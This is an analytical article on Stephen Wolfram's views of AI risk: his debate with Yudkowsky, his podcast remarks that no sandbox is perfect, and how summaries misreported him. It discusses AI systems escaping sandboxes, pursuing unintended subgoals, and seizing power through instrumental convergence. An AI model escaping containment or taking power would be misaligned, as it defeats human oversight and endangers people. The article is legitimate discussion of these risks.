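Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about this directly in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, published on 11 November 2024. The episode lasts more than four hours and also covers consciousness, digital immortality and quantum mechanics. The part labelled in the contents list as a debate about extinction risk starts only after three and a half hours. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post written the next day, says that the two men worked hard to understand each other and had connected by the fourth hour.

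Wolfram and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on where an AI's goals might come from. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who already believed that powerful AI would kill everyone, reports that Wolfram considered how small accidental quirks in a trained system could lead to unwanted behaviour later, and came to think that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that nobody had intended. This fits well with his own experiments from that summer, in which training found whatever pieces of computation happened to work, so his theory supports Yudkowsky on this point.

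Wolfram and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an unintended goal would usually be lethal. The listener reports that Wolfram compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells. Nature produces a huge variety of shell shapes, and each ends up with some role in its environment. By analogy, an AI with a strange goal might find a niche. Yudkowsky's answer is instrumental convergence, since a capable AI, unlike a shell, can change its environment to suit its goal.

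Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears are still unsure how far instrumental convergence reaches. The listener could see why an AI told to build as much manufacturing capacity as possible would be dangerous, but found it harder to explain why one asked to design a safe fusion reactor, without building it, would go to such extremes. In the comments on the post, one reader gave the example of an AI that wants to prevent nuclear war for decades. The reader argued that it would have to keep every government from making new bombs, and that the power to do that amounts to the power to take over the world. The post's author suspected that there were easier ways.

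According to the listener, Wolfram ended by asking Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, because they didn't share the same intuitions. This exasperated the listener, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to build those intuitions. But the request was fair, because most of the remaining disagreement was about how often a goal chosen more or less at random leads a powerful AI to kill people, and neither man had a calculation that could settle it.

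Wolfram's other interviews suggest much the same outlook. He told Reason magazine that AI was mainly a further stage of automation, according to The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*. On Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he again compared intelligence to weather systems and geological processes. In 2026 his company's publishing arm reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook, and Wolfram kept the chapter "So Will It End Badly?"

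In a livestream in June 2026, Wolfram said that threatening to punish AIs that misbehave might not work, because people don't expect an AI to care what happens to it. He suggested that society could instead put such an AI in a kind of prison, cut off from everyone else, and guessed that this might also lead AIs to behave better. The proposal could work for a bot that cheats people online. For the kind of AI that Yudkowsky describes, people would have to notice the danger in time and keep the AI isolated, and Wolfram had said in 2023 that no sandbox was perfect.

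One reader of the listener's post had estimated a 20 per cent chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose further ambitious frontier AI research within 18 months, or by about May 2026. In the June livestream, Wolfram was still telling researchers to use the best AI tools they could get.

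## How clips and summaries reported the conversation

The episode opens with a short excerpt from the discussion of sandboxes, before Fridman introduces his guest. Wolfram asks how many constraints AIs should have before people put them in charge of weapons, and the excerpt ends with the remark that an AI knows about sandboxes and has the tools to crack them. Podcasts often open this way to keep people listening. Anyone who stopped soon afterward heard nothing else about AI risk, because the rest comes about two hours later.

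The excerpt is very short. VoiceRank, which reproduces the video's description, lists 93 seconds for the whole introduction, including Fridman's welcome. The audio edition's introduction lasts almost seven minutes, probably because of advertisements, so "Dangers of AI" starts earlier in the video (at 2:01:07) than in the audio.

The excerpt leaves out Wolfram's smaller worry, that code written by ChatGPT might delete all his files. It also leaves out his explanation, based on irreducibility, of why sandboxes fail, and his statement that he doesn't expect machines to wipe us out.

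The closing remark appears to be Fridman's, so the excerpt ends with the host's view of sandboxes instead of Wolfram's. Fridman describes an AI clever enough to look for a way out. If that were the only danger, a less clever AI, or one that had never encountered the idea of a sandbox, might be safe. Wolfram's explanation is less reassuring because the wrong input can defeat a sandbox even if nobody chose it deliberately. Security testers find holes in ordinary software this way, by feeding it huge amounts of random data.

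### Clips, press and forums

There is no sign that Fridman's separate channel for short clips posted one from this discussion of AI risk, or that anyone else's clip of it went viral. A clip of Wolfram explaining Rule 30 exists, but its title suggests that it comes from an earlier interview.

The episode's title, *ChatGPT and the Nature of Truth, Reality & Computation*, doesn't mention danger, and at least one other show referred to a different part of the conversation. According to Summify's page on Wolfram, the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show, mentioned an interview with Fridman in which Wolfram described the difference between inferential and computational models, which is roughly the difference between a chatbot that guesses the next word and a system that calculates an answer. The All-In episode's title refers to news from June 2023, so the hosts almost certainly meant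 this interview.

Later that year, Northeastern University's news story *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future* (2023) reported Wolfram's comparison of AI with nature, but its source was a lecture he gave there, not the podcast.

Forum readers have argued at more length about Wolfram's 2024 debate with Yudkowsky. In the comments on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one reader complained that Wolfram was too keen to return to his pet ideas. The reader summed up Yudkowsky's frustration as telling Wolfram that the forest was on fire and being told that they first had to define fire. The reader introduced this line with "something like", so it may not be what Yudkowsky said, and repeating it without those words would present a summary as a quotation.

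### Three machine-written summaries

Three companies, Summify, TwinMind and Chaindesk, have put short software-generated summaries of the four-hour episode online. The summaries give different accounts of the danger of AI, even though they are all based on the same conversation. They aren't authoritative on what Wolfram said, and three examples can't show how common any reading of him is. The table compares them with the episode's opening excerpt.

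| Part of the conversation | Opening excerpt | Summify | TwinMind | Chaindesk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs in charge of weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI-written code that deletes files | No | No | No | No |
| Sandboxes can fail | Yes, in Fridman's words | No | Yes | No |
| Irreducibility as the reason they fail | No | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction is unlikely | No | Yes | No | No |
| An ecosystem of AIs | No | Yes | No | No |

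No column includes Wolfram's example of deleted files, although it was the most ordinary harm he mentioned and the easiest to imagine happening to you. A program with a bug and permission to delete files could cause it without weapons or a hostile AI.

Summify's summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode includes only the optimistic half of Wolfram's view. It describes scenarios in which AI wipes everyone out as "less likely" because the world is irreducible, which is a fair account of what he said. But its list of key insights states as fact that concerns about existential risk "often oversimplify" reality, without attributing the opinion to Wolfram or mentioning that Yudkowsky and many others disagree. The summary also omits Wolfram's use of irreducibility to explain why sandboxes fail.

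Summify adds that people would keep the role of choosing objectives. Wolfram did see that as the human role, but in his March 2023 essay he is more careful about whether people will stay in charge. He asks readers to assume that humans have at least some control over AIs, and later says an AI constitution would have to settle whether humans are in charge at all.

TwinMind's notes list a concern about AI systems escaping sandboxes because of computational irreducibility, but they don't explain why Wolfram didn't expect extinction. They are closer to his reasoning than the episode's own opening is, since they correctly identify irreducibility as the cause. The word "escaping" is slightly misleading because it suggests an AI that wants to get out, while Wolfram's point also covers a harmless program that happens to disrupt the software around it.

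TwinMind's summary also includes the possibility of an AI "takeover" through auto-suggestion, which the other two summaries leave out. An AI that only makes suggestions could end up deciding a great deal if people usually accept them. No sandbox would prevent this, because the suggestions are what people wanted from the AI.

Chaindesk's summary gets Wolfram's point about sandboxes almost backwards. It begins with AIs controlling weapons and stresses "the importance of sandboxing". A question-and-answer section at the end calls sandboxing crucial for isolating an AI and preventing unintended consequences, but doesn't warn that it might fail.

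The likely cause is the opening excerpt. Chaindesk divides the episode into dozens of short chapters, and the first, on AI and sandboxing, comes before the one on who Wolfram is, just as the excerpt does in the video. So a passage of less than 93 seconds, presumably chosen to catch the viewer's attention, became the first item in a summary of more than four hours of video. The summary turns Wolfram's question about how much sandboxing AIs should have into a recommendation. It also omits the final remark about cracking sandboxes, the excerpt's only hint that they can fail.

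Chaindesk's later chapters on existential risk and ethics both mention computational irreducibility. But they only list it alongside other topics, such as "AI supremacy" and "security concerns", so a reader can't tell what Wolfram thought followed from it.

Sandboxing is still good advice, even if a capable AI could escape. Wolfram asked what sandboxing to use, which would make little sense unless he thought some sandboxing was better than none. But Chaindesk's version could persuade someone to give an AI more power in the belief that a sandbox will contain it.

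Podcast Mentions' *Books Mentioned on Lex Fridman Podcast #376*, a longer, unsigned article, makes a subtler version of the same mistake. It reports that Wolfram stressed the need for sandboxing and pointed out the limits of "current computer security models". The word "current" suggests that better models could remove those limits, but Wolfram thought they were permanent for any sufficiently sophisticated sandbox.

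Podcast Mentions and Chaindesk also confuse irreducibility with its opposite, which reverses Wolfram's view of what people can predict. Podcast Mentions defines "computational reducibility" as the idea that knowing a system's rules doesn't always let you predict the outcome, which is what irreducibility means, though the article uses the right word further down. Chaindesk similarly describes reducibility as helping people recognise tasks that they can't simplify. The two terms sound alike, so the error may have come from an automatic transcript. Chaindesk's page also turns Boolean algebra into "Bule and algebra", which looks like a transcription error.

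### Is alignment "basically impossible"?

In a comment below Wolfram's March 2023 essay, one reader wrote that irreducibility appears to make AGI "alignment" basically impossible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and aligning it means making it pursue what people want.) The reader thought irreducibility also ruled out Yudkowsky's scenarios, such as an AI designing a bioweapon that kills everyone at once. The comment is about the essay, so it isn't evidence of how listeners understood the podcast, but it combines the two halves of Wolfram's view, which none of the three summaries did.

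But the reader went further than Wolfram on both points. The essay gives some support to the first. Wolfram compares ethical principles for AIs to the axioms of mathematics, and argues from Gödel's theorem that there is no general way to tell whether a set of principles is consistent or whether it settles every ethical question. Adding more principles never fully solves the problem, because new situations can always come up.

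Human law has much the same defects, and people live with them by amending it. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw, a legislature can change the law or a judge can set a precedent. Wolfram says this himself, and he worries about a world that AIs run on their own under a constitution that can't be amended. That is a good reason to keep revising the rules. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible while people can still correct the AIs, which requires noticing the problem in time and having the power to fix it.

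The second half of the comment has a simpler flaw, which is that an attacker doesn't need certainty. Irreducibility may mean that an AI can't be sure its bioweapon will work, but an attacker can take that chance, whereas people who want a guarantee of safety need the AI to behave well every time. Making a dangerous pathogen also doesn't require predicting everything it will do, since many have evolved without anyone predicting what they would do, though killing everyone at the same moment would be far harder.

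Wolfram seemed to endorse the first half of the comment in a different interview, with the podcaster Joe Walker. The forum post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* quotes the exchange. Walker suggested that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible, and Wolfram answered "Yes." But the claim was Walker's, and Wolfram's explanation was about values. He said there is no mathematical definition of what we want AIs to be like. The obvious suggestion, he said, is that they should be like people, but then people object that humans have all kinds of problems.

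This would be a problem even if AIs were perfectly predictable, because two people can know exactly what an AI will do and still disagree about whether it should. Defining a rule is also different from guaranteeing that a program follows it. "Never deletes this folder" is precise enough for any programmer, but it may be very hard to prove that a particular program obeys it. Walker's question was about defining alignment, so Wolfram's "Yes" isn't an admission that nobody can make an AI safe.

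### Common paraphrases

The claim that Wolfram sees no threat may come partly from his description in the essay of computational irreducibility as "coming to the rescue". In context, he means only that it protects against an apex intelligence. He also writes in the essay that even a carefully written AI constitution will "undoubtedly" have some results that people don't like.

| Paraphrase | What Wolfram said or wrote | Verdict |
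|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed safety is impossible" | In the essay, nobody can guarantee what an irreducible system will do, apart from particular reducible features. In the recording, no sandbox is perfect. | Close to the essay, but apparently not his wording, and it omits his exception. |
| "Wolfram says AI will escape" | In the recording, no sandbox is perfect. The remark about cracking sandboxes appears to be Fridman's. | Wrong. He described a weakness and didn't predict an escape. |
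| "Wolfram says AI is no threat" | In the recording, he doesn't expect machines to wipe us out. In the essay, AIs are new and may not have the balance that nature seems to have. | Wrong. He doubts extinction but expects some harm. |
| "Wolfram recommends sandboxing" | In the recording, he asks how much sandboxing AIs should have and says that none is perfect. | Half right. It leaves out his main point. |
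| "Wolfram says alignment is impossible" | In the interview with Walker, there is no mathematical definition of what people want AIs to be like. | Too strong. He was answering a narrower question. |
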